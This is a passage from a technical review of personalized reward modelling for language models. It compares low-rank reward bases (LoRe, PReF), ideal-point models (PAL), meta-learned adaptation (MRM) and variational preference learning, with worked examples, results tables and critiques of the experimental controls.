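3. Adjust the network and the user weights together to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices, with an L2 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

The SVD crudely treats each single choice as a probability, but it only has to find a reasonable region to start from.

For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits the weights by logistic regression, again with an L2 penalty. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit after one comparison, because larger weights in the right direction always make the observed choice more probable. LoRe's constraint prevents this, but after one comparison the best fit puts all the weight on whichever base function most favours the chosen response. PReF also selects the questions it asks the user, while LoRe uses whatever comparisons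 are available.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two stabilizers by training ten models on the same data with different random seeds. When they replaced the SVD initialization with a random one, results varied much more between seeds, especially for new users. Removing the L2 penalty also increased the variation. A developer who trains only one model would benefit from using both, since omitting either makes the results depend more on the seed.

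Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the number of base functions on their simulated version of PRISM, with 40 comparisons per new user. Accuracy rose up to about six functions and then flattened. The singular values of the training table, which measure how much each successive pattern explains, levelled off at about the same point. They suggest using the point where the singular values level off to choose $B$ without training a series of models.

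The figure of six is weak evidence about how many dimensions human preferences have. Each added function means another weight to estimate from the same 40 answers, so the curve could flatten because the extra functions are useless or because 40 answers are too few to estimate their weights well. The choices were also simulated, and a language model working from a page of survey answers may well express simpler tastes than the person who filled in the survey.

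### The base functions are not unique

Different base functions can give identical predictions. For any invertible $B \times B$ matrix $M$,

$$W\Phi = (W M^{-1})(M\Phi),$$

so a model with weights $WM^{-1}$ and functions $M\Phi$ assigns every user the same rewards as the original. In the example above, replace the two functions with their sum and their difference. The gap between A and B changes from $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $(0.2, 1.4)$. The weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ become $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the reward gap is still 0.38. No quantity of comparisons can favour one version over the other.

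Different sets of reward functions can give the same predictions, which limits how far anyone can interpret the individual functions and weights. If one function seems to measure humour, another equally good solution might instead have two functions that each partly measure it. Weights from two training runs are therefore not comparable, and a user's large weight on function 3 means nothing until somebody has settled on a particular set of functions.

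Shenfeld and colleagues noticed the problem when the weights or the functions became very large during training, and they added the L2 penalty partly to fix the scale. In theory, the penalty doesn't fix it, because it applies only to the weights. Halving all the weights and doubling all the functions shrinks the penalty without changing the predictions, so the optimum would have tiny weights and huge functions. In practice, PReF trains for only 500 or 1,000 steps from the SVD start, which presumably keeps it from drifting that far. The penalty doesn't fix the orientation either, since rotating the weight vectors doesn't change their lengths.

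LoRe's constraint removes more of the freedom because the functions must be corners that enclose all the users, which rules out arbitrary rescaling. But if all users are well inside the corners, many other sets of corners would enclose them too. The basis is close to unique only when some users lie at or near each corner, as in the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, where nearly every user follows one of the ten reward models.

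To interpret PReF's functions, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the principal components of the learned features, which are the perpendicular directions along which the responses vary most. They showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each component and asked for a label. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits they had used to build the Attributes dataset, which is good evidence that the shared space contains the right distinctions. But the axes depend on the scale that training happened to give each feature, so another run could produce a different list of labels.

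### LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled reward model trained on the same frozen embeddings. The table shows ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits, with standard deviations of about one point.

| Dataset | Pooled, seen users | LoRe, seen users | Pooled, unseen users | LoRe, unseen users | Gain for unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 86.3 | 94.3 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 6.9 |
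| PersonalLLM, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 87.8 | 94.6 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| PersonalLLM, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 3.0 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 66.2 | 6.2 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 63.2 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 2.4 |
| PRISM | 64.0 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 | 10.0 |

LoRe leads in every row. It also did better than the two other personalized methods in the comparison, whose results often fell for unseen users. On PRISM, the ideal-point model PAL nearly matched LoRe for seen users, at 70.8%, but reached only 59.0% for unseen users, below the pooled model.

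The PersonalLLM results show that the fitting procedure works when its assumption holds, which it does by construction for these noise-free simulated users. LoRe still had to learn suitable base functions from the data and estimate a new user's weights from nine comparisons, and it did both well. As expected, the gain shrinks as $\alpha$ rises and users become more alike.

On TL;DR, where the preferences come from real workers, LoRe's lead over the pooled model for unseen users fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 seen users supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. LoRe hardly improved, while the pooled model rose by more than four points. This suggests that the pooled model was short of data, since 100 comparisons per user gave it only 2,000 comparisons to fit 4,096 parameters. If the gap came from differences in taste, it would be strange for extra data to close so much of it,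 because a pooled model can't tell users apart however much data it has.

The gain is largest on PRISM, which has the least information about each user. It would be surprising if fewer than four noisy choices identified a person's tastes well enough to add ten points of accuracy. In a different test, with simulated users and no noise, Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model was only 57.5% accurate after three comparisons, about five points below their pooled model. When Lee and colleagues retrained LoRe and a pooled model on PRISM with a smaller language model, LoRe was 60.0% accurate and the pooled model 60.1%.

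### Separating personal weights from a better shared model

Part of LoRe's gain on PRISM may come from the shared basis. Suppose every user received the same weights $\bar w$, the average over seen users. The reward would be $\bar w \cdot A\,e(x,y)$, which is linear in the embedding. The pooled baseline is also linear in the embedding, so it could represent the same reward. If LoRe with average weights beats the pooled model, the improvement must come from training, for example from giving each user equal influence or from how the optimizer behaves with more parameters than data. That improvement would be useful, but it would not come from personalization.

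A control could separate the effect of better shared training from the effect of personalization. It would keep LoRe's trained basis and predict each unseen user's held-out choices with three sets of weights: weights fitted to the user's own comparisons, the average weights of the seen users, and weights fitted to a randomly chosen stranger's comparisons. The improvement from the pooled model to the average weights would measure the effect of shared training, and any further improvement from the user's own weights would measure the effect of personalization. The stranger's weights would show whether fitting to the right person matters, since they are estimated with the same noisy procedure from the wrong person's data. If all three sets reached about 71% accuracy on PRISM, LoRe would simply be a better pooled model there.

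Bose and colleagues do show that, with the basis fixed, LoRe's accuracy for unseen users rises as those users supply more comparisons. This is suggestive, but it doesn't replace the control, because a new user's first few comparisons also carry information about what nearly everybody likes. Accuracy would also rise if the weights only moved from an arbitrary start towards the population's average.

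Barreto and colleagues ran something close to the opposite control, which keeps the personal weights but trains the features without user identities. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each property, which gives $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible users. They trained a reward-feature model with 32 features on the choices of 60 users and tested it on 500 others. They gave the model only the users' choices, not the 13 properties.

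| Model | Comparisons from the new user | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | None | 62.6% |
| Pooled model's features with personal weights | 10 | 62.9% |
| Nonlinear personalized model, three hidden layers | 10 | 55.4% |
| Nonlinear personalized model, three hidden layers | 100 | 57.1% |
| Reward-feature model | 10 | 70.5% |

Using personal weights on the pooled model's features barely improved results. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without regard to who made each choice miss the differences between users. That may be right, but the two models also differed in the number of weights fitted to each user's ten comparisons. The pooled model has 1,024 features and needed a weight for each, while the reward-feature model needed only 32 weights. A fairer test would first compress the pooled features to 32.

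They also placed ten of the user's choices in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, and asked which response the user would prefer next. Both performed at about chance. These users judge responses by unusual features, such as the number of adverbs, which a language model judging by general quality is unlikely to consider. For a user who preferred the more helpful response, Gemini scored 62.0% with the ten examples and 63.4% without them, so it seems not to have used the examples there either.

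In another experiment, they treated each of PersonalLLM's ten reward models as a user, trained on nine and adapted to the tenth with 50 comparisons. This is a harder test of the low-rank assumption than LoRe's use of PersonalLLM, because the tenth model need not be a weighted sum of features learned from the other nine. They did the same with eight reward models on UltraFeedback. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and the personal weights on pooled features. Before training, they removed all pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority, so the advantage applies only to contested pairs.

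### More people or more comparisons from each

A reward basis can only include tastes that appear in the training data, so it matters how many people supply them. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. For $m$ people with $n$ comparisons each, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

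$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n}+v_{\text{between}}\right)}\;\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here $v_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and $v_{\text{between}}$ is the variance across people of their average loss. Collecting more comparisons per person shrinks only the first term, so the bound never reaches zero for a fixed group of people.

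As an illustration, suppose the variance is 0.1 within people and 0.02 between them, with 1,000 comparisons in total and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound is 0.30 for ten people with 100 comparisons each, 0.06 for 100 people with ten each, and 0.03 for 1,000 people with one each. By this measure, PRISM is a better design than TL;DR because it spreads its comparisons over many more people.

However, the result applies to a reward model that is already fixed, and it doesn't account for the data needed to learn each person's weights. Training LoRe or PReF on one comparison per person would work poorly, because a single choice is too little to estimate how that person differs from the rest. A sensible design would recruit as many people as possible while still having each person answer enough questions to estimate their weights.

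### Principal components without user identities

If useful base functions could come from anonymous comparisons, developers could use the large preference datasets that don't record who chose. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try this with a method called decomposed reward models. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, which gives a vector $z$. They compute the principal components of these vectors and use each component as a base function, with no further training. For a new user, each component's weight depends on how well it predicts that user's comparisons by itself:

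$$k_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss of component $i$. These weights are nonnegative and add up to one, so, as in LoRe, a user can reverse a taste only if the set contains the opposite direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and Luo and colleagues note that both directions need considering.

They motivate the method with an argument that preference training and principal component analysis look for similar directions, though they call the link approximate. The algebra supports less than that. For small rewards, a reward direction $v$ trained with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ satisfies

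$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z]-\tfrac14\,\Sigma v-2\lambda v=0,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$. Luo and colleagues centre the vectors so that $\mathbb{E}[z]=0$, and leave the constant in front of $\Sigma v$ unspecified. Its value is $-\tfrac14$, and the equation then becomes $\Sigma v=-8\lambda v$. Since $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is $v=0$. The centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is the information that preference training uses. The principal components show how the responses in a pair tend to differ, whichever one people choose.

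The method may still work, because people plausibly care about the directions along which responses differ a lot. Luo and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and on RPR, a test set with separate categories such as humour and scientific rigour. They treated each category as a user, with five comparisons per user for RPR and 15 for RewardBench. They also tried 100 random directions in place of the first 100 components. The table gives average accuracy. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, it shows the better result.

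| Source of embeddings | Benchmark | One trained reward function | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat model | RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
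| Gemma 2 9B chat model | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

With the Gemma reward model, random directions, used as a control, accounted for 72% of the improvement on RPR and 67% on RewardBench. Most of that gain therefore came from having many directions to reweight, more than from the particular directions used. With the chat model's embeddings, random directions did much worse than the single trained function on RPR, and the principal components were clearly worth computing.

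Luo and colleagues also report the best single component for each category. One component of the Gemma reward model, for example, scored 96.4% on humour, against 69.0% for the trained function. These best scores are too optimistic because they chose the best of 100 components using the test questions themselves, and some RPR categories have only 80-odd questions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Barreto and colleagues that reweighting identity-blind features gains nothing. The choice of users probably explains much of the difference. A reward model's embedding is likely to represent humour and scientific rigour already, so a few examples are enough to find the right mixture. It is less likely to represent adverb counts. Luo and colleagues' users are also topics with a single consistent criterion, which makes them easier to identify than a person with several mild preferences.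 Real people may differ in taste over something that varies little between the two responses in a typical pair. Principal component analysis would rank that direction low or drop it, because it doesn't take into account whether people disagree about it. A model trained with user identities could learn it from who chose which response.

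## Ideal points and meta-learning: other ways to share structure between users

The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, places users and responses in the same space. The closer a response lies to a user's ideal point, the more the user likes it. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) describes this point as the features of a hypothetical favourite item. The model can represent the preferences of the many people who like answers of moderate length, whereas a reward function that measures brevity gives the shortest available answer the highest score.

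### Distance as a reward

Let $z(x,y)$ be the position of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $a_u$ be the ideal point of user $u$. With squared distance, the reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert z(x,y) - a_u\rVert^2,$$

and the Bradley–Terry model turns differences in reward into choice probabilities as before.

The distances have to reflect what people care about. Two answers can lie far apart in a language model's embedding because their wording differs, even if nobody prefers one to the other. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) therefore learn the distance measure from the comparisons, along with the ideal points. All users share one measure, which stretches some directions and shrinks others, and each user has their own ideal point.

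Expanding the squares for two responses at positions $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives

$$r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2) = \underbrace{\lVert z_2\rVert^2 - \lVert z_1\rVert^2}_{\text{same for all users}} + \underbrace{2\,a_u\cdot(z_1 - z_2)}_{\text{linear in the user's point}}.$$

The term $\lVert a_u\rVert^2$ cancels, so an ideal-point model in $d$ dimensions is a reward basis with $d+1$ functions. Each user's weights on the $d$ coordinates of $z$ are $2a_u$, and every user's weight on the last function, $-\lVert z\rVert^2$, is one. A reward basis with the same functions but unrestricted weights could represent every ideal-point user and other users too.

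### A user who wants moderate length

Suppose length, in hundreds of words, is the only coordinate. The table shows the rewards of three answers for users with different ideal points.

| Ideal point | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −16 | −9 | −4 |

The user at 2 prefers the middle answer to either alternative with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$. The user at 5 prefers longer answers, because all three are shorter than this user's ideal.

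A reward basis whose only function is length gives the answers scores of $w$, $2w$ and $3w$, so the middle answer can never win. For the moderate user, the best fit is $w = 0$, which predicts even odds for every pair. Adding squared length as a second function lets the middle answer win. Weights of 4 and −1 give scores of 3, 4 and 3, the same as the second row of the table plus a constant. A plain basis can represent a preference for medium length, but it has to learn a curved function and estimate two weights where the ideal-point model needs one coordinate. PReF's neural network could learn such a function. LoRe's base functions are linear in a frozen embedding, so LoRe can represent it only if the embedding already contains something like squared length.

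The ideal-point model uses one fewer weight because it assumes that everyone's reward curves in the same way. It therefore can't represent a user who doesn't care about length, or one who likes a single line or a full essay but nothing in between. If someone picks 100 words over 300 half the time, the model places their ideal length at 200 words and predicts a clear preference for it. But that person might be indifferent to length, or want short answers to some questions and long answers to others. Only comparisons that include medium-length answers can distinguish these cases.

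The difference between "shorter is better" and "about this long" matters most when the reward guides a language model. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a model personalized to simulated users who always chose the shorter of two summaries generated empty summaries. Li and colleagues consider this correct, since an empty summary is optimal for such a user. An ideal-point model wouldn't automatically avoid this, because always picking the shorter summary is consistent with an ideal length of zero. To learn an ideal length above zero, the model would need comparisons that include some summaries the user finds too short.

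### PAL's two versions

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies ideal points to language models. It learns $K$ prototypes that all users share, and describes each user by nonnegative weights that sum to one. For a new user, it fits only these weights.

In the first version, PAL-A, the prototypes are points $p_1,\dots,p_K$. A neural network $f$ maps both the responses and the user's mixture of prototypes into the learned space:

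$$r_u(x,y) = -\Big\lVert f(x,y) - f\Big(\sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,p_k\Big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

If $f$ is linear, PAL-A is a special case of LoRe's formula. When the weights add up to one, the squared distance to a weighted average of points equals the weighted average of the squared distances to those points, minus a quantity that doesn't depend on the response, so PAL-A makes the same predictions as a reward basis whose $k$th function is the negative squared distance to the $k$th prototype. An equal mixture of prototypes at 100 and 300 words represents a user who wants 200 words, whereas in LoRe an equal mixture of a function that rewards length and its negative represents a user who doesn't care about length. If $f$ is a deep network, the reward is still linear in the mapped point, plus the shared term, but it is no longer linear in the weights.

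The second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a function $g_k$ that takes a prompt and returns a direction, and the reward measures how well the response's direction agrees with the user's mixture:

$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)\cdot\sum_k w_{u,k}\,g_k(x) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\big[f(y)\cdot g_k(x)\big].$$

A prototype can now favour short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. The right-hand side shows that PAL-B is a reward basis with the same constraint on its weights as LoRe.

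PAL-B can still represent a preference for moderation because $f(y)$ always has length one, so $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every response and the shared term in the expansion vanishes. For example, if the short, medium and long answers lie on the unit circle at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, a user whose ideal direction is 45 degrees gives them scores of 0.71, 1 and 0.71, and the medium answer wins.

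As with LoRe, a new user can fall outside the region that the prototypes enclose, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalize to that user.

### Fixed types of user

A simpler way to share structure is to sort users into a few types and train a reward model for each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents this as a compromise between one reward model for everybody and one per person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) gives the objective, in which each user counts towards whichever of the $K$ reward models best explains that user's choices:

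$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\sum_u\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_u}\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big).$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits its user types by expectation–maximization, alternately assigning each user to the best-fitting reward model and retraining each model on its assigned users. It then trains a single policy that favours whichever type is currently worst off, so it uses the types for fairness and doesn't personalize the output.

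Fixed types are a mixture in which each user puts all the weight on one component. With only a "short" type and a "long" type, the moderate user has to join one of them. The short type correctly predicts that this user prefers 200 words to 300, but wrongly predicts 100 over 200. The long type makes the opposite mistake. A third type would fix this, but five attributes that each have a low, a medium and a high setting would need $3^5 = 243$ types. An ideal-point model needs five coordinates per user, and six well-placed prototypes can enclose all the combinations.

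Types have the advantage that each can have any reward function, with no shared curvature or distance measure. If a population consists of a few groups, PAL can find them too. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 users at three points in a plane. PAL-A's accuracy was 72% with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. With two prototypes, one ended up near a true group and the other roughly midway between the other two groups.

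### What PAL's results compare

Following a design by Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues ran their main test on text with TL;DR posts and summaries and simulated choices. They relabelled the data of the ten workers who had labelled the most pairs, so that seven always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter one. Another 31 workers, relabelled the same way in a ratio of about 70 to 30, serve as unseen users. The main baseline is P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method, which trains a language model together with an embedding for each user. The "large" PAL models fine-tune a small language model, OPT-350M, while the "tiny" ones freeze it and train only small networks on top.

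| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, seen users | Accuracy, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without personalization | 6.7 billion | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, large | 352 million | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, large | 352 million | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A, tiny | 1.6 million | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-B, tiny | 2.4 million | 79.5% | 74.9% |

PAL used two prototypes and ten comparisons from each unseen user. Chen and colleagues' abstract reports a 36-point lead over P-DPO for these users, which comes from using those comparisons at all, because P-DPO gives every new user the same generic embedding and so cannot tell the two groups apart. The task is also very easy to personalize. A program that counted words and checked one earlier choice would get nearly every answer right, and one that always picked the longer summary would satisfy about 70%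 of users.

PAL-B needs far less computing power. The abstract gives a 100-fold reduction in parameters, but the counts in the table differ by a factor of 19. P-DPO also produces a language model that can write summaries, whereas PAL only scores them.

PAL-A, the version with a fixed ideal point, did much worse for new users. Raising the number of comparisons from 10 to 100 increased the large model's accuracy only from 73.4% to 74.4%. Its 90% accuracy for seen users shows that the space contains suitable points for both groups, and 100 noise-free choices are more than enough to choose between them. The poor result is therefore more likely due to the procedure that fits the weights than to a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default.

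The second headline result involves no personalization. Pick-a-Pic is a collection of people's choices between two AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues ran PAL-B on it with a single prototype, which gives every user the same reward, because the labellers followed strict guidelines and rarely disagreed. Only 5.6% of the training pairs judged by different users had conflicting labels. On test images that didn't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B scored 70.5% and PickScore, the previous best model, scored 68.0%. PAL-B trained 6.3 million parameters and PickScore 986 million, but PAL-B also needs a frozen image encoder about as large as PickScore. This shows that a small network on top of good embeddings can make a strong pooled reward model.

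To test personalization on images, Chen and colleagues tinted some of the pictures and had one simulated group prefer warm colours and another cold ones. With the most tinting, PAL-B reached 95.2% and a pooled model 75.4%. As in the TL;DR experiment, each group wants one of two extremes and nobody wants something in between, so neither experiment tests what distinguishes ideal points from a plain reward basis.

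### Meta Reward Modeling: learning where to start

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which keeps the linear reward basis but changes how the system fits a new user's weights. LoRe minimizes the user's convex loss fully, so the starting weights make little difference. MRM takes only one or a few gradient steps, so the fitted weights stay close to the starting weights, and training can choose starting weights that suit many users.

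The technique adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (2017). MRM splits each seen user's comparisons into a support set $S_u$ (10%) and a query set $Q_u$ (90%) and trains in two nested loops.

1. The inner loop imitates the arrival of a new user. It begins at the shared weights $w_0$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$ down the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on the support set: $w_u = w_0 - \alpha\nabla L(w_0; S_u)$.
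2. The outer loop computes the loss of the adapted weights on the query set, $L(w_u; Q_u)$. It then changes both $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce this loss across users.

The outer loop thus optimizes how well the weights work after a step, which need not favour the weights that work best without one.

For a single comparison, the inner step is $w_u = w_0 + \alpha(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's base scores minus the rejected response's, and $p$ is the probability that the starting weights gave to the user's actual choice. The less probable the choice, the further the step moves the weights. Suppose $w_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, $\Delta = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The starting weights give the choice a probability of 48%. One step moves them to about $(0.08, 0.82)$, which raises the probability to 60%.

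The actual experiments used far smaller steps. Cai and colleagues used two base functions, one inner step and the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on TL;DR. Adam's first step changes each parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so a PRISM user's two weights would each differ from the shared starting values by about 0.001. A change that small can affect predictions only if the base functions produce very large scores. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy for unseen users rises with the number of comparisons, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. But they didn't report the accuracy of $w_0$ without adaptation, which would show how much of MRM's performance comes from adapting to each user.

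### Users who are hard to fit

MRM gives more influence in training to users with a high loss after adaptation. In each training batch, it sets a threshold $\tau$ at the median query loss and multiplies each user's loss $L_u$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Each batch contains two users. If their losses are 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60, so the harder user's loss counts 1.5 times as much. Concentrating on the hardest 10% of users instead of the hardest half reduced accuracy, even for the worst-off users. The weighting treats a high loss the same way whether it comes from unusual tastes, which a better model could learn, or from inconsistent answers, which it couldn't.

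The weighting had a small effect. On PRISM, average accuracy among the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen users was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but picking out the lowest scores could produce this even if MRM did better than guessing for every user. For example, if MRM were 65% accurate for everyone and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

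### Results on PRISM and TL;DR

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on the participants' own choices in PRISM and the workers' own choices in TL;DR. The table shows accuracy for unseen users, averaged over 20 random splits. MRM appears twice because its best results use embeddings from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, while most competing methods use V1.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user |
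|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MRM, V1 embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM, V2 embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

With the same embeddings, MRM beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues mark only the V2 results as statistically significant, and some of the advantage in those results comes from the better embeddings.

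When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights independently, without the learned start, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's and below the pooled model's. Fitting weights from scratch to a handful of choices was thus less accurate than not personalizing at all. Meta-learning adds 1.8 points, of which 0.7 is a gain over the pooled model and the rest makes up for the accuracy lost by fitting from scratch.

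MRM's advantage over LoRe depends on the dataset. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *PerSPL* while testing their own method. For unseen users, MRM was ahead by 1.4 to 1.9 points on TL;DR and 0.8 on HelpSteer2 with simulated users, but behind by 2.0 on PersonalLLM. It was also 1.2 points behind on Chatbot Arena, which records real users' choices between chatbot answers. There MRM scored 77.2%, compared with 78.1% for the pooled model.

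A later method applies the same idea to far more parameters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, start from shared weights and give each user an adapted copy of certain matrices inside the reward model. If $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$, the user's matrix is

$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top,$$

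where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is a learned direction associated with high reward. For a new response with activation $k$, the matrix's output shifts along $v$ in proportion to $\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$, which measures how much more the response resembles the user's past choices than the rejected alternatives. The update needs no backpropagation when a new user arrives, because the formula gives the gradient directly. As in MRM, training optimizes the shared weights for their accuracy after the update. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 5.85 percentage points over the best competing methods.

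## Variational preference learning: a user as an inferred latent variable

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents a user by a probability distribution over possible preferences. LoRe, PAL and MRM instead fit a single set of weights to a new user's comparisons, with no measure of how uncertain those weights are.

### Updating a belief about the user

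Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Offered a short and a long answer, a type A user picks the short one with a probability of 90%, and a type B user does so with a probability of 10%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that somebody who picks the short answer is type A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.90.$$

A second short choice raises the chance to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)\approx0.99$. If the second choice is long instead, the two choices cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. A question that both types answer the same way doesn't change the chance.

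The prediction for the next choice averages over the two types. After one short choice, the chance of another is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$. Assuming the user is certainly type A would give 90%, which is too confident after a single answer.

This calculation needs a list of types and the probability of each answer under each type. VPL replaces the list with a latent variable $z$, a vector that can take any value, and learns from the data how $z$ affects choices.

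### The encoder and the reward model

The language version of VPL infers $z$ from a user's labelled comparisons $C_u$ in the following steps.

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the two responses in each comparison into one vector.
3. A self-attention layer, which weighs the comparisons against each other, combines these vectors and outputs a mean $m_u$ and a standard deviation $s_u$ for each coordinate of $z$.

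Together these steps form the encoder. Its output is a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the distribution of $z$ given the user's answers:

$$q(z\mid C_u)=\mathcal N\big(m_u,\operatorname{diag}(s_u^2)\big).$$

The reward model takes the embedding of a new response together with a sample of $z$ and outputs $r(x,y,z)$. The Bradley–Terry model applies as before, with $z$ as an extra input:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,z)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z)\big).$$

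The reward model has to combine the response and $z$ nonlinearly. If it only added a term for the user to a term for the response, the user's term would cancel when two responses are compared. LoRe multiplies user weights by base functions, whereas VPL's network can learn other ways of combining the response and $z$. For a new user, VPL infers $z$ in one pass through the encoder, without any fitting.

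### The evidence lower bound

Training should make the recorded choices probable. Since nobody observes $z$, the probability of a user's choices $D_u$ is an average over every value $z$ could take, and this integral has no closed form. VPL maximizes a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound:

$$\log\int p(D_u\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(D_u\mid z)\big]}_{\text{fit to the choices}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}.$$

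The prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, is the distribution assumed for $z$ before observing any of the user's choices. The first term is high when the reward model predicts those choices well for the values of $z$ to which the encoder assigns high probability. The second term penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior, which discourages strong conclusions about the user from weak evidence.

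The two-type example shows how the terms trade off. After one short choice, the exact log-probability of the data is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.693$.

| Belief that the user is type A | Fit | KL term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| 100% | −0.105 | 0.693 | −0.799 |

Certainty gives the best fit, but the penalty for it outweighs the gain. The bound is highest at 90%, the posterior probability from Bayes' rule, where it equals the exact log-likelihood. In general, the bound falls below the exact log-likelihood by the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior, so raising the bound also improves the encoder's approximation.

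With a Gaussian posterior and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL divergence from the standard normal prior and carries no information about the user. One with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 1.44 nats.

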